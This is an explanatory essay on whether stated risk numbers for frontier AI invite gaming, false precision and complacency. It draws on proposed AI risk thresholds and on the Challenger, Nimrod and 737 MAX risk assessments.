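# Do stated risk numbers invite gaming, false precision and complacency?

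## Risk targets, risk estimates and three worries about them

A risk target is a stated limit on how likely a given harm may be. Regulators have long set such limits for aircraft, nuclear plants, ships and rocket launches. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, sets a limit of less than one in a billion flight hours for failures that would prevent an airliner from flying on and landing safely. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) converts that to one such failure in about 114,000 years of continuous flight. Since 2024, some researchers have argued that the companies building the most capable AI systems should work to similar limits. Critics doubt that an official figure would make anyone safer. They expect companies to produce estimates that fit the limit, officials to trust those estimates more than the evidence warrants, and everyone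 to relax once the estimated risk is within the limit.

### Target, estimate and proxy

"The risk number" can mean a target, an estimate or a proxy, and people often switch between these meanings when they argue about it. Suppose a couple planning an outdoor wedding decide to hire a tent if the chance of rain is above 20%. That 20% is a target, the most risk the couple will accept, and no measurement could prove it wrong. If the forecast gives a 15% chance of rain, that 15% is a risk estimate, a claim about the world that could be wrong. Without a forecast, they might look at a barometer and hire the tent if the reading drops below some mark. The reading is a proxy, which is easier to measure than the risk and tends to change with it.

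Safety regulation also uses targets and estimates. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites the UK nuclear regulator, which treats a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million. Those figures are targets, and a safety analysis of the plant has to supply the estimate. For AI, the paper describes two proxies for risk, which are what a model can do and how much computation went into training it. What a model can do is an imperfect guide to risk because the harm also depends on who uses the model and how well society has prepared. Training computation is a rougher guide because it only roughly indicates what the model can do, but it is easy to measure early. The EU's AI Act uses it as a first filter, with a line at 10^25 operations.

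### From failure paths to an estimate

Where accidents are common, engineers can estimate their rate by counting them. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without its test driver stepping in. Its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, provided that the roads and other drivers' behaviour stay the same. Nobody can fly a new airliner for a billion hours before selling it, so engineers use probabilistic risk assessment. This method breaks an accident into chains of events, gives each event a probability and combines the probabilities. Event trees work forward from a first mishap to its possible consequences, and fault trees work backward from the accident to its possible causes.

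Suppose, with invented figures, that a hospital wants to keep the chance of a blackout in its operating theatres below 1 in 1,000 a year. Its engineers find two paths to a blackout. In the first, the public grid fails (1 in 10 a year) and the backup generator then fails to start (1 in 50). Both must happen, so the probabilities multiply: 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002. In the second, a fire breaks out in the switch room (1 in 1,000 a year) and the sprinklers do not work (1 in 10), which gives 0.0001. Either path is enough to cause a blackout. If the two are unrelated, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.002) × (1 − 0.0001), or about 0.0021. That is roughly 1 in 480 a year, so the hospital misses its target.

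So the hospital buys a second generator. If the two machines fail independently, both fail together 1 time in 2,500, and the yearly risk drops to 0.00014, about one in 7,000. The hospital now passes easily. But suppose half of all generator failures come from bad fuel, and both machines draw on the same tank. Then they fail together about 1 time in 100, and this change in the fuel assumption makes the yearly risk eight times higher, about one in 900, which is over the limit. Dalrymple and colleagues likewise say that two components that each fail at most once in n times will fail together at most once in n² times only if their failures are independent.

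In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) apply both kinds of arithmetic to attacks that AI might assist. They multiply probabilities when an attacker must complete every step, and use the "at least one" formula when any of several routes would be enough. They also warn that an analyst who combines several routes into a single small probability will understate the risk.

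### Proposed limits for AI

Much of the danger from advanced AI may depend on a few companies' decisions, such as whether to start a large training run or release a model. Koessler and colleagues point out that a company accepts some level of risk each time it goes ahead, whether or not it names one. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable, but they could define those thresholds by capabilities, risk estimates or other factors. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) find no number for acceptable risk in the EU's AI Act, the US government's AI Risk Management Framework or the Council of Europe's AI convention. Recent laws in California and New York define a catastrophe as death or serious injury to more than 50 people or damage of more than a billion dollars, but they set no limit on the probability of one.

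In May 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues proposed that developers equip an AI system with a mathematical model of the world it acts in, a formal statement of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system will respect that statement or puts an upper bound on the probability that it will not. Society could then decide how many harmful events of a given size to tolerate each year. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), such methods could not yet support strong assurances about how the most advanced systems behave.

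One of the paper's co-authors, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, has since suggested a figure. In pre-trial testimony on 2 December 2025 in Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's turn to profit, quoted in PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, he said that the extinction risk humanity would accept as reasonable was "closer to 1 in 100 million per year", and he compared it with the background risk from asteroids. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), Russell gives the same figure as a limit on the yearly chance of losing control of AI, which is a different event from extinction, and compares it with nuclear reactor requirements. Nuclear limits also vary with the harm in question, as the UK figures of one in 10,000 and one in a million show. The number is therefore better read as a rough statement of how little risk Russell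 thinks people would tolerate than as the result of a calculation. Asked whether any reliable method could put a percentage on extinction risk, he called it very difficult, partly because nobody understands how the systems work, so he has a target but no estimate he trusts to compare with it. He complains that the heads of AI companies offer guesses between one in ten and one in three and can neither justify nor improve them. He told the Indian broadcaster NDTV that governments should set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence.

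Other proposals are more modest. Campos and colleagues, at the research group SaferAI, give the example of a limit set at a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. They would translate the limit into pairs of measurable thresholds, so that a model that reaches a given score on dangerous tasks may proceed only with safeguards of a given strength. Levy and Perl would have a public authority set an acceptable failure probability and the conditions of use. Statistical tests would then put an upper bound on the system's real failure rate. They demonstrate the idea on an automatic braking system. Their tests cover random failures but not deliberate attacks, so the method is better suited to car safety than to preventing terrorists from misusing a chatbot.

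Anterola and colleagues want a common minimum that outsiders can audit. They start from expected yearly harm, which they calculate as the number of attempts times the chance of success times the damage per success. They conclude that the evidence on biological weapons is too thin to support any number. They do calculate one for cyberattacks, from inputs they describe as illustrative, but the lowest trigger they propose does not depend on it. That trigger is, for now, a test of ability, which requires extra safeguards if a model completes a simulated 32-step break-in to a corporate network at least once in a fixed number of trials. The more recent *CENTRY* (2026) sets out a "risk budget" that would cap the expected harm from each component of an AI system, but leaves the size of an acceptable budget to be settled for each field of use.

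Developers mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability that trigger extra safeguards. Nine of the 12 company policies that the evaluation group METR examined in 2025 had them, and Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, still describe them as the usual stand-in for a limit on risk. OpenAI's 2025 framework has a threshold for models that can automate entire cyber operations against reasonably well-defended targets, but it doesn't specify a probability of attack or an amount of damage. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one developer 0% on stating its risk tolerance in numbers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives the industry's reason, which is that AI has little accident history and may fail in new ways, whereas aviation limits rest on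 data and on failures that engineers understand well. Koessler and colleagues largely accept this. They recommend that companies state a limit on risk, use it to help set the capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds.

SaferAI replies, in *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, that a capability threshold already contains an implicit number. If pressed about a scenario that could kill a million people, someone defending a threshold will say that they put the probability at perhaps 5% and can live with that. Once the 5% is stated, other people can challenge it. Figures in common units also let a regulator compare a cyber risk with a biological one, or one company with another, and add risks together. US rocket launches, for example, used to have separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast. The regulator replaced them with a single limit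 of 100 in a million, close to their total of 90 in a million. Estimates can also be checked later against what happened. SaferAI's example is nuclear power, where the early estimates were poor, but producing them made the methods public, and outside criticism then improved both the estimates and the plants. Koessler and colleagues add that a limit fixed in advance keeps a company from deciding afterwards that whatever risk it found was acceptable, though they concede that it also gives the company a stronger reason to produce a low estimate.

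### What would count against each worry

Gaming, false precision and complacency are predictions about behavior, so they can be tested. The test has to compare numerical limits with limits stated in words, which have their own weaknesses. If a problem is just as common where nobody states a number, the number did not cause it. Ziosi and colleagues note that companies may bend the definitions in a classification scheme to get into a lighter category. They also warn that a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, can create a false sense of safety, and a safety case need not contain any probabilities.

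Gaming means choosing methods, data or definitions that make the reported figure pass without lowering the risk. If it happens, estimates of the same hazard should fall when a license, money or a reputation depends on them. Koessler and colleagues argue that because risk estimation leaves so much to judgment, a company could reach the result it wants "with an added veneer of plausibility". The hospital's engineers could do this by leaving out the shared fuel tank, without misstating any of the remaining probabilities in their report. A falling estimate is not enough to show gaming, since a target is supposed to push people to reduce the risk. There would be less reason to worry if assessors with a stake in the result gave the same figures as assessors without one, or if accidents turned out to be no more frequent than the regulated companies had estimated.

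False precision means stating a figure more exactly than the evidence allows. People at NASA, for example, put the chance of losing a space shuttle at between one in 100 and one in 100,000, and a report that gave only one of those figures would have hidden the disagreement. Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical scores can compress uncertainty in this way, especially when officials use them to compare unlike risks or allocate resources. The worry is that readers then trust the figure more than they should. This would be wrong if decision-makers discounted a weakly supported number as heavily as a weakly supported sentence, for instance by demanding a wider safety margin. Good results from back-tests, which compare past estimates with later events, would also count against it, because they would justify trusting the figure.

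The complacency worry is that people become less vigilant once they meet a target. If so, we would expect inspections to become rarer, safety budgets to shrink, and staff to stop looking into near misses, events that could have become accidents. Steady or rising effort after the target is met would count against this claim, and so would an equal decline at organizations that never had a target. The form of the target may matter. An operator whose risk is between the UK nuclear regulator's upper limit and its lower line must keep reducing it until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Comparing plants under that rule with similar plants under a plain pass mark would show how much of any decline in vigilance comes from the pass mark itself.

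## Challenger: one failure in 100 or one in 100,000

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. A rubber seal called an O-ring had failed in a joint of one of its two solid-fuel boosters, letting hot gas escape. President Reagan appointed a commission under William Rogers to investigate. One member, the physicist Richard Feynman, found that working engineers at NASA put the chance of such a loss at roughly one in 100, while managers put it at one in 100,000. The story only partly supports the warning against official risk numbers that people often draw from it, because NASA had spent most of the previous twenty years avoiding such numbers.

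### Apollo drops its calculations

At the start of the Apollo moon program, NASA seemed willing to use probabilities to choose between mission designs. In *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, the NASA systems engineer Harry Jones cites one resulting calculation in which 30 astronauts would die before three came back safely, and another that put the chance of success below 5%. He says the NASA administrator feared that "the numbers could do irreparable harm" and stopped the work.

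The documentation for this episode is weaker than its fame suggests. NASA's own guide to probabilistic risk assessment introduces it with the words "Legend has it". *NASA Overview of PRA*, a set of slides by Boyer (2018), gives the reason as an estimate that people believed was too high, and doesn't mention publicity. Accounts of the figures differ too. *Apollo 11's chance of failure*, a message-board thread that draws on a 1996 article by J. R. Fragola, gives success probabilities of 0.88 for the Saturn V rocket, 0.90 for the command module and 0.95 for the lunar module, which multiply to a 75% chance of a successful mission. The thread also says NASA had originally hoped for no more than one failed mission in 100 and one lost crew in 1,000. If that is right, Apollo had numerical targets, its estimates fell far short of them, and NASA gave up estimating.

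The unwelcome estimates were probably also wrong. The risk analysts Paté-Cornell and Dillon (2001) explain in *Probabilistic risk analysis for the NASA space shuttle* that Apollo's analysts dealt with uncertainty by entering a pessimistic failure rate for each subsystem, when they should have used an average and reported the uncertainty separately. The errors compound when the subsystems are combined. Suppose, with invented figures, that a mission needs 50 subsystems to work and each has a 1% chance of failing. The mission will succeed about 61% of the time. An analyst who enters 5% for each subsystem, to be safe, will calculate an 8% chance of success.

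Apollo landed on the moon in six of seven attempts. It lost nobody in space, although a fire during a ground test in 1967 killed three astronauts. If each mission had had a 5% chance of success, a record that good would have been a one-in-ten-million event. Jones thinks the frightening forecasts, together with the fire, made engineers work so hard on safety that Apollo did better than forecast. Paté-Cornell and Dillon think the odds were never that bad. Both explanations may be partly right, and we can't tell from seven attempts how much each contributed. Within NASA, the success discredited the method. The head of Apollo reliability and safety concluded that "Statistics don't count for anything" and that careful design was what reduced risk.

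### The booster figures before 1986

The shuttle had much less support in Congress than Apollo had, and NASA promoted it with large promises. *Space Program Advocacy Can Distort Project Management and Damage Systems Engineering* (Jones, 2019) recounts that James Fletcher, the NASA administrator, first spoke of sixty flights a year. A retired NASA official told an interviewer that some colleagues "began to confuse desire with reality" and assessed risk by what people thought was acceptable, without checking the assessment.

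The shuttle program made most safety decisions without probabilities. Engineers asked what would happen, at worst, if each part failed. A part whose failure could destroy the shuttle went on a Critical Items List. NASA policy forbade flying with such a part unless managers approved a waiver, which engineers justified in a written rationale.

NASA had to estimate the risk of a shuttle accident because it planned to launch Galileo, a plutonium-powered planetary probe, on a shuttle, and an accident could have scattered the plutonium. A contractor studied the risk and found that solid-fuel boosters had failed in about one launch in 40. NASA's sponsor for the study set that history aside and assumed a failure rate of one in 1,000, or even one in 10,000, based on "engineering judgment". Air Force reviewers complained that the new figures had "no quantitative justification at all" and said the record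 suggested about one in 100. NASA's Johnson Space Center, in an internal analysis, put the probability of booster failure at one in 100,000.

Paté-Cornell and Dillon describe how such figures got into the early risk assessments. NASA gave analysts small budgets, restricted their data and required them to use its experts' opinions. The experts put the chance of a booster failure at one in 100,000 without formally analyzing how a booster might fail. The assessments then put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew at about one in several thousand flights. A shuttle can't be safer than its boosters, so an analyst who had used the contractor's figure of one in 40 would have got a total risk of at least one in 40.

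The figure of one in 100,000 also appeared in too many different estimates to be the result of a calculation. Johnson used it for a booster, and managers used it for both the main engines and the whole shuttle. These figures cannot all be right, because if the boosters and the engines each destroy one flight in 100,000, together they destroy about one in 50,000, even without counting the rest of the vehicle. Paté-Cornell and Dillon write that people at NASA often quoted such probabilities casually, for single subsystems or for entire missions, to express confidence.

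A Johnson document from February 1985 defended the low figures by stating that, because the shuttle carried people, "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the Rogers Commission's report, Richard Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or ought to be. The document had confused an estimate of the probability with a target for it.

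### Feynman's evidence

For the boosters, Feynman relied on Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, who had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about one in 25. Many of those were early flights of new designs, so Feynman thought one in 50 was a fairer figure for a mature rocket. Special care over parts and inspection might bring it below one in 100, but he doubted that the technology of the day could reach one in 1,000. Because a shuttle has two boosters, the risk of a booster failure on each flight is double these figures.

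NASA officials objected that these rockets had carried no crew. The objection has some merit, since engineers take more care over crewed rockets. But Feynman had already allowed for experience and extra care when he lowered the failure rate from one in 25 to one in 100, a fourfold improvement. Getting from one in 25 to one in 100,000 would require a 4,000-fold improvement. A shuttle that safe should also have flown without trouble, but it had been having near failures.

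He then examined the three liquid-fuel main engines, which had worked properly on Challenger's last flight, to see whether NASA's weaknesses went beyond the boosters. In about 250,000 seconds of operation, mostly on test stands, the engines had failed seriously about 16 times. Thirteen failures came in the first half of that time and three in the second, which suggested that the engineers were fixing problems. Feynman guessed that there would be at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. An engine runs for about 500 seconds on a mission, so that meant at least one surprise per 500 engine-missions. Having three engines might make the risk per flight higher, but the shuttle could contain some failures or abort on two engines. He settled on a risk of at least one in 500 per mission from unknown faults alone, and known but unsolved problems added to that risk.

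Other people gave him very different figures for the same engines. Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made them, estimated one failure in 10,000 missions. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which oversaw the work, estimated one in 300. NASA management claimed one in 100,000, and an independent engineer who consulted for NASA thought one or two in 100 was reasonable.

The engineers disagreed widely among themselves, which doesn't fit the popular version of honest engineers facing deluded managers. Marshall's engineers put the risk more than 30 times as high as Rocketdyne's did, and Rocketdyne's estimate was closer, as a ratio, to management's than to Marshall's. Rocketdyne had a commercial interest in a reliable engine, which could explain its low figure. But Marshall also depended on the shuttle's success, and its engineers' estimate was close to Feynman's, so a stake in the result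 isn't enough to explain who was optimistic. Feynman gathered some of these views in informal interviews, so they are better evidence of how widely people disagreed than of any group's considered position.

### A safety factor of three

The numbers that mattered most in the decision to keep flying were not probabilities. O-rings sealed the joints between the segments of the shuttle's boosters. The design did not allow for any erosion, but hot gas burned into a ring on the shuttle's second flight, and it happened again on later flights. Sometimes gas also got past a ring, which engineers called blow-by.

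When officials considered whether Challenger was safe to launch, they looked back at flight 51-C, on which gas had eroded a sealing ring to a depth of one third of its radius. In an experiment, engineers had found that a ring did not fail until it was cut one full radius deep. That was three times the depth of the erosion, so officials concluded that the seal had "a safety factor of three".

Feynman replied with the example of a bridge. An engineer who wants a safety factor of three chooses materials that can bear up to three times the expected load, to allow for heavier traffic than planned or flaws in the steel. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under ordinary traffic, the design has failed, and the uncracked two thirds is not a safety margin. The same reasoning applied to the O-rings, which were not expected to erode at all.

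He also objected to the model that officials used to predict erosion. It assumed that erosion increased with heat raised to the power 0.58, an exponent chosen as the best fit to data on a similar material. Some data points lay at twice the curve's value and others at half. A ring with a predicted erosion of one third of a radius could therefore easily lose two thirds, which would cut the factor of three to 1.5. That estimate leaves out the strength of the gas jet, which depended on holes in the joint's putty and which nobody could predict. Blow-by also showed that a ring could fail without eroding all the way through. Giving an exponent to two decimal places when the data scattered by a factor of two is a clear case of false precision, and it came from ordinary engineering practice in an organization that avoided risk estimates.

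Paté-Cornell and Dillon make a more general complaint about safety factors. Engineers define them in several ways, and the same factor can correspond to different chances of failure in different systems. A part with a factor of two may be safer than another with a factor of three, and engineers can't tell which is safer without working out how each part fails.

### The turbine-blade rule

Feynman found a similar loosening of the limits on how long the main engines could run. NASA seems to have begun with a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rule that an engine could be certified for a given running time only after two sample engines had each run for twice that time without failing. The plan was to certify engines for ten missions, so each sample would have to last for twenty.

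Parts wore out much faster than the designers had intended, and technicians kept replacing them. No whole engine could then serve as a sample, so NASA applied the rule to components and stopped insisting on ten missions. Inspectors found cracks in many of the turbine blades in the high-pressure fuel pump. The FAA counted a cracked blade as a failure. The earliest crack turned up after 1,375 seconds of running time at full power, and NASA made that the new limit.

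Officials argued that the 1,375-second limit still satisfied the factor of two, because one turbine had run for 3,800 seconds without a crack and half of that is 1,900. Feynman listed three faults in this argument. First, it relied on one turbine, while two others that had run at least as long had 17 cracked blades between them. Second, it replaced half the safe running time with the time at which a crack had appeared. Third, the crack could have formed earlier, because the last inspection without cracks had been at 1,100 seconds. Later tests did find cracks at 1,150 seconds. If NASA had applied the factor of two to the last clean inspection, the limit would have been 550 seconds. Challenger's final flight was due to bring one engine very close to 1,375 seconds.

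Eventually officials argued that only a completely broken blade should count as a failure. By that definition no engine had ever failed, and cracks became a matter for the maintenance staff. Feynman conceded that this might be reasonable. Three engines had run for about 3,000 seconds with a few cracked blades, none of which had broken, and a redesigned blade had so far shown no cracks. But he questioned whether anyone knew that a crack would always grow slowly enough.

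This comes closer to gaming than anything in the history of the one-in-100,000 figure. When the hardware could not meet the limit, officials changed the sample, the margin and finally the definition of failure until the hardware passed. The limit was in seconds of running time, so critics of risk targets can't blame what happened on a probability. They can fairly say that a probability would have been easier to manipulate, since anyone can measure running time.

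### How the unexpected became normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan named this kind of slide the normalization of deviance. Her chapter in a NASA history volume (Vaughan 2006, *NASA Cultures*) describes how people trying to do the job properly came to accept damage that the design did not allow. After the first O-ring erosion, engineers inspected the ring, worked out a safety margin and concluded that the joint could tolerate even more damage. That decision became the precedent for the next one. Vaughan said in Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy* that NASA "continually expanded the bounds of acceptable risk".

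The evidence that reached the engineers made this easier. Sometimes a flight with erosion was followed by one with little or none, so they believed they had fixed the problem. Bad cases happened in such unusual conditions that nobody expected a repeat. When erosion became frequent, people took it as a sign that the booster was behaving as predicted. NASA lowered the problem's official risk category, and each safe landing seemed to confirm the decision.

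In Vaughan's account, the margin calculation was much of the reason the erosion came to seem acceptable. This is the shuttle's strongest evidence for the fear that numbers make people comfortable with danger, since "a safety factor of three" made a warning sign look like spare capacity. But engineers calculated the margin after the damage, to interpret it. Nobody had set an acceptable level of erosion in advance, and such a limit would have exposed the problem on the second flight if NASA had kept to it.

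Vaughan rejects carelessness and complacency as explanations. NASA did stop flights when people recognized a clear threat, such as a cracked fuel duct in a main engine. She blames a shortage of money, which turned Apollo's technical culture into a "culture of production" concerned with schedules, hierarchy and procedure. People who had followed every rule felt sure they had done all they could. The Rogers Commission had put more weight on poor communication. *Power to Explore*, the Marshall center's official history, describes that interpretation as dominant ever since.

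### Did the number do harm?

The one-in-100,000 figure mainly supports the charge of false confidence. Nobody had calculated it from the ways a shuttle might fail, and it was not a regulatory limit, so there was no target to game. *Reliability and Failure in NASA Missions* (Jones, 2015) quotes Feynman's closing remarks, which offer two explanations. Managers may have wanted to reassure the government and protect their funding, or they may have believed the figure because they did not talk to their own engineers. If the first is right, concern about funding would have lowered the risk estimate, as critics of risk targets also predict. The evidence is not enough to tell which explanation is right, although NASA's chief engineer still put the risk at about one in 100,000 after the accident, "based on engineering judgment", when the claim could no longer have reassured many people.

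The sponsor's treatment of the booster data is more damaging. The sponsor had an estimate based on the record but substituted a much lower one in a study that NASA needed because the probe carried plutonium. Jones does not report that the sponsor was trying to get below a particular limit, but the substitution shows that a risk assessment gives little protection if the organization that wants to launch can choose the inputs.

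It is harder to show that the official probability made anyone less careful. After the accident, NASA asked an outside committee to audit its safety work. The committee's report, the National Research Council's *Post-Challenger Evaluation of Space Shuttle Risk Assessment and Management* (1988), found that NASA had not used probabilistic assessment directly in its shuttle decisions. Managers based those decisions on engineering arguments and waivers. If they hardly consulted the figure, it can't have done much to make them complacent.

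The committee found similar problems in the unquantified system. The rationales for keeping critical items seemed biased toward proving the design safe and sometimes ignored significant evidence against it. NASA also waived an average of two launch criteria per launch. These criteria were the kind of limits, stated in words, that people propose as a safer alternative to risk numbers.

The demand for numbers did cause trouble on the eve of the launch. Engineers warned that the weather would be much colder than on any earlier flight, but they couldn't prove that the seals would fail. Jones writes that the formal launch process required quantitative data, not just an engineer's concern, to cancel a flight. Managers who had accepted weak numbers as grounds for flying then demanded strong ones to cancel. Any rule that gives more weight to quantified claims can have this effect, unless the people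 who want to go ahead carry the burden of proof.

### Jones against Vaughan

Jones thinks Vaughan and the official inquiries began their accounts too late. He believes the fundamental cause of the accident was the Apollo-era decision to abandon risk analysis. Without an estimate of the danger, the shuttle's designers put the crew beside the fuel tanks and rockets rather than above them, as in Apollo. They also left out a launch abort system and a means of escape, and covered the vehicle in fragile tiles. By the time anyone argued about O-rings, most of the risk was already in the design, and a better safety culture could have removed only some of it. He points out that NASA's later crew capsules, which it designed with risk analysis, look much more like Apollo.

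The two explanations overlap more than Jones allows. He says that NASA accepted the dangerous design to save money and weight and to keep its political support, which resembles the production pressure Vaughan describes. Vaughan explains why people kept flying a shuttle with a known fault, and Jones explains why the shuttle had so little protection when the fault caused an accident. His further claim, that risk analysis would have changed the design, is weaker, because NASA replaced the contractor's risk figure for the boosters when it was unwelcome.

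The loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003 is a partial test, because NASA had gone back to risk analysis by then. In the early 1990s it commissioned a study of the heat-shield tiles on the shuttle's underside. Paté-Cornell and Dillon report that these tiles accounted for about 10% of the risk of losing a shuttle, and that 15% of the tiles accounted for 85% of that share. Part of the danger came from insulation that broke off the external fuel tank and hit the tiles. Different NASA centers managed the tank and the tiles. About ten years later, a piece of the tank's insulation broke a hole in the front edge of Columbia's wing, and the shuttle broke up on its way home with seven people on board. The study had covered a different part of the heat shield, so it did not predict this accident exactly. But analysts had estimated the risk from falling insulation, and NASA kept treating it as a maintenance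 problem, much as Vaughan would expect. Jones could reply that by the 1990s it was too late to redesign the shuttle.

### The return of probabilities

The National Research Council's committee recommended in 1988 that NASA apply probabilistic risk assessment to the shuttle as soon as possible, mainly to set priorities. NASA formally gave equal treatment to every item whose failure could destroy the shuttle, however unlikely the failure was. After the accident, a review increased the Critical Items List from 2,369 entries to 4,686, far more than senior managers could watch closely. The committee argued that giving them all equal attention could make the shuttle less safe by distracting managers from the most likely failures.

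It also had a sensible answer to false precision, which was to combine flight records, tests, engineering models and expert judgment into a curve showing how probable each possible failure rate is. If most of the curve lies in the unsafe range, engineers should change the design or the procedure. If the whole curve lies in the safe range, the remaining uncertainty matters little. If the curve covers both, NASA needs more tests rather than another expert opinion, because the curve already includes what the experts know. Under this rule, nobody could have resolved the doubt about the boosters by assuming a failure rate of one in 1,000.

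The committee did not want NASA to "subordinate sound technical judgement to numerical analysis", and wrote that numbers should not drive decisions directly. But it also proposed that NASA could stop considering failure scenarios that contributed less than 0.01% of the total risk. This would save a great deal of work, but if analysts wrongly judged a scenario to be negligible, nobody would look at it again.

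NASA was slow to agree. Some staff thought the money would do more good strengthening the shuttle, and others distrusted probabilities that relied on judgment. Two trial studies, one of the shuttle's auxiliary power units and one of a system that pressurized its main propulsion, gave them reasons to reconsider. A few items accounted for most of the risk, and the analysts found several important ways the systems could fail that NASA's earlier methods had missed. They also found that a spare power unit could add danger, because each unit could leak hydrazine, a fuel that can burn or explode.

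Galileo still needed launch approval, and this time NASA had to pay for an independent assessment. It covered only the ascent, and its median estimate of the chance of a shuttle failure was one in 78. The analysts reported a range of uncertainty around that figure and concluded that the risk to the public from the plutonium was low. So NASA could have admitted that the shuttle was dangerous without giving up its case for launching the probe. A 1995 study, the first attempt to cover every phase of a mission, put the chance of losing the shuttle and its crew between one in 76 and one in 230. That study left out some components and outside hazards on the assumption that they added little risk, so it may have been somewhat optimistic. Even its lowest estimate was more than 400 times management's old figure of one in 100,000.

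Scientific American's *Editor's Commentary* reports that NASA's stated estimate of the risk at the time of the Columbia accident was one in 145 per mission. NASA now also sets limits on the risk of losing a crew in its return to the moon. The limits are one in 40 for lunar operations and one in 30 for an Artemis mission as a whole, according to a March 2026 report by its Inspector General, quoted in *1 in 30 Artemis greatness and risk* from the newsletter 1517.

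## Nimrod and the Boeing 737 MAX: assessments that met the standard

NASA flew the shuttle for years without a serious estimate of its risk. The Royal Air Force's Nimrod and Boeing's 737 MAX both had formal risk assessments, which makes them harder cases for anyone who sees such assessments as the remedy. For both aircraft, specialists listed the hazard that later killed people, gave it a mild rating and got the assessment approved. Fourteen people died on a Nimrod in 2006, and 346 died in two 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019.

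### The Nimrod safety case

The Nimrod, a patrol aircraft developed from the Comet airliner, entered service in 1969. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 refueled in mid-air on a mission over Afghanistan. According to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, the crew got a fire warning 11 minutes later, and the aircraft exploded soon after their last radio call. Fuel had reached a duct that carried very hot air, probably after overflowing during the refueling. The fire was in a bay that the crew couldn't reach and that had no fire-suppression system.

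The defense secretary appointed a barrister, Charles Haddon-Cave, to investigate, and he published *The Nimrod Review* in October 2009. Its executive summary, which Parallel Project Training reprints as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, traces the danger to three design decisions: fitting the hot-air duct in about 1969, extending the system in about 1979 and making mid-air refueling a permanent feature in about 1989.

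The safety case was the best chance to catch the problem. New regulations in 2002 required one for every military aircraft, and work on the Nimrod's had already begun. The work lasted from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to the review, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did the first two phases. The Ministry of Defence team that managed the Nimrod fleet did the third, and the defense technology company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser.

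BAE left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", often with only a vague note that somebody should do further work. Hazard H73, a fire started by the hot-air duct, was both open and unclassified. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave its customer the impression that the work was finished. Haddon-Cave concluded that BAE deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left unresolved. The ministry's team did not read BAE's reports carefully, and QinetiQ signed off without reading any of them.

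The ministry's team then graded the outstanding hazards itself and rated H73 "Tolerable". Army Technology reports that George Baber, who had led the team, later told the inquest that the team had graded an explosion in that bay as "improbable", and that a higher grade would have led to further action. The team could not have thought that an explosion in flight would do little damage, so the rating must have depended on its belief that one was unlikely.

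The team had little basis for that belief. Nimrods had been leaking fuel since the 1970s. Haddon-Cave's chapter on the period, reproduced in UKMAMS OBA's *XV230 Chapter 13*, says nobody had monitored the trend in leaks or analyzed past failures of the duct. In November 2004 a duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. The safety case was four months from completion, but Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* says nobody considered what the rupture meant for it.

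### What Haddon-Cave meant by paperwork

Compliance theater is safety work that satisfies a requirement on paper and does little to find or reduce danger. Haddon-Cave described something very close to it when he called the Nimrod safety case a "paperwork" and "tick-box" exercise. He also thought there were too many documents, but this criticism was about how people approached the work. They assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they set out to collect documents that would demonstrate its safety when they should have been looking for ways it might catch fire.

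Thirty years of flying was weaker evidence than it seemed, because the aircraft and its use had changed by the time the team assessed it. For about the first twenty years the aircraft did not have the permanent refueling system, and from the late 1990s, when it was also getting old, the RAF flew it much harder.

In a later speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), Haddon-Cave listed a dozen faults he had found in military safety cases generally. Consultants who might never have seen the aircraft wrote long reports, partly to justify their invoices. They gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, a fault the National Research Council committee also found in NASA's list of critical parts. Auditors checked whether people had followed the process, but not whether the conclusions were right. Very few of the people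 who flew and repaired the Nimrod at its home base knew its safety case existed. He added that Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail disaster had already heard much the same about the railways, including a former inspector's remark that auditors tended "to chase paper trails".

The exercise identified a fire at the hot-air duct as a hazard and gave it a number, but it failed at the next step, when somebody had to inspect the bay, ask how often fuel leaked there and notice that it had no fire suppression. A count of unfinished hazards would also have been very informative, because it would have been hard for anyone to sign off the work if BAE had told the ministry that 40% were still open.

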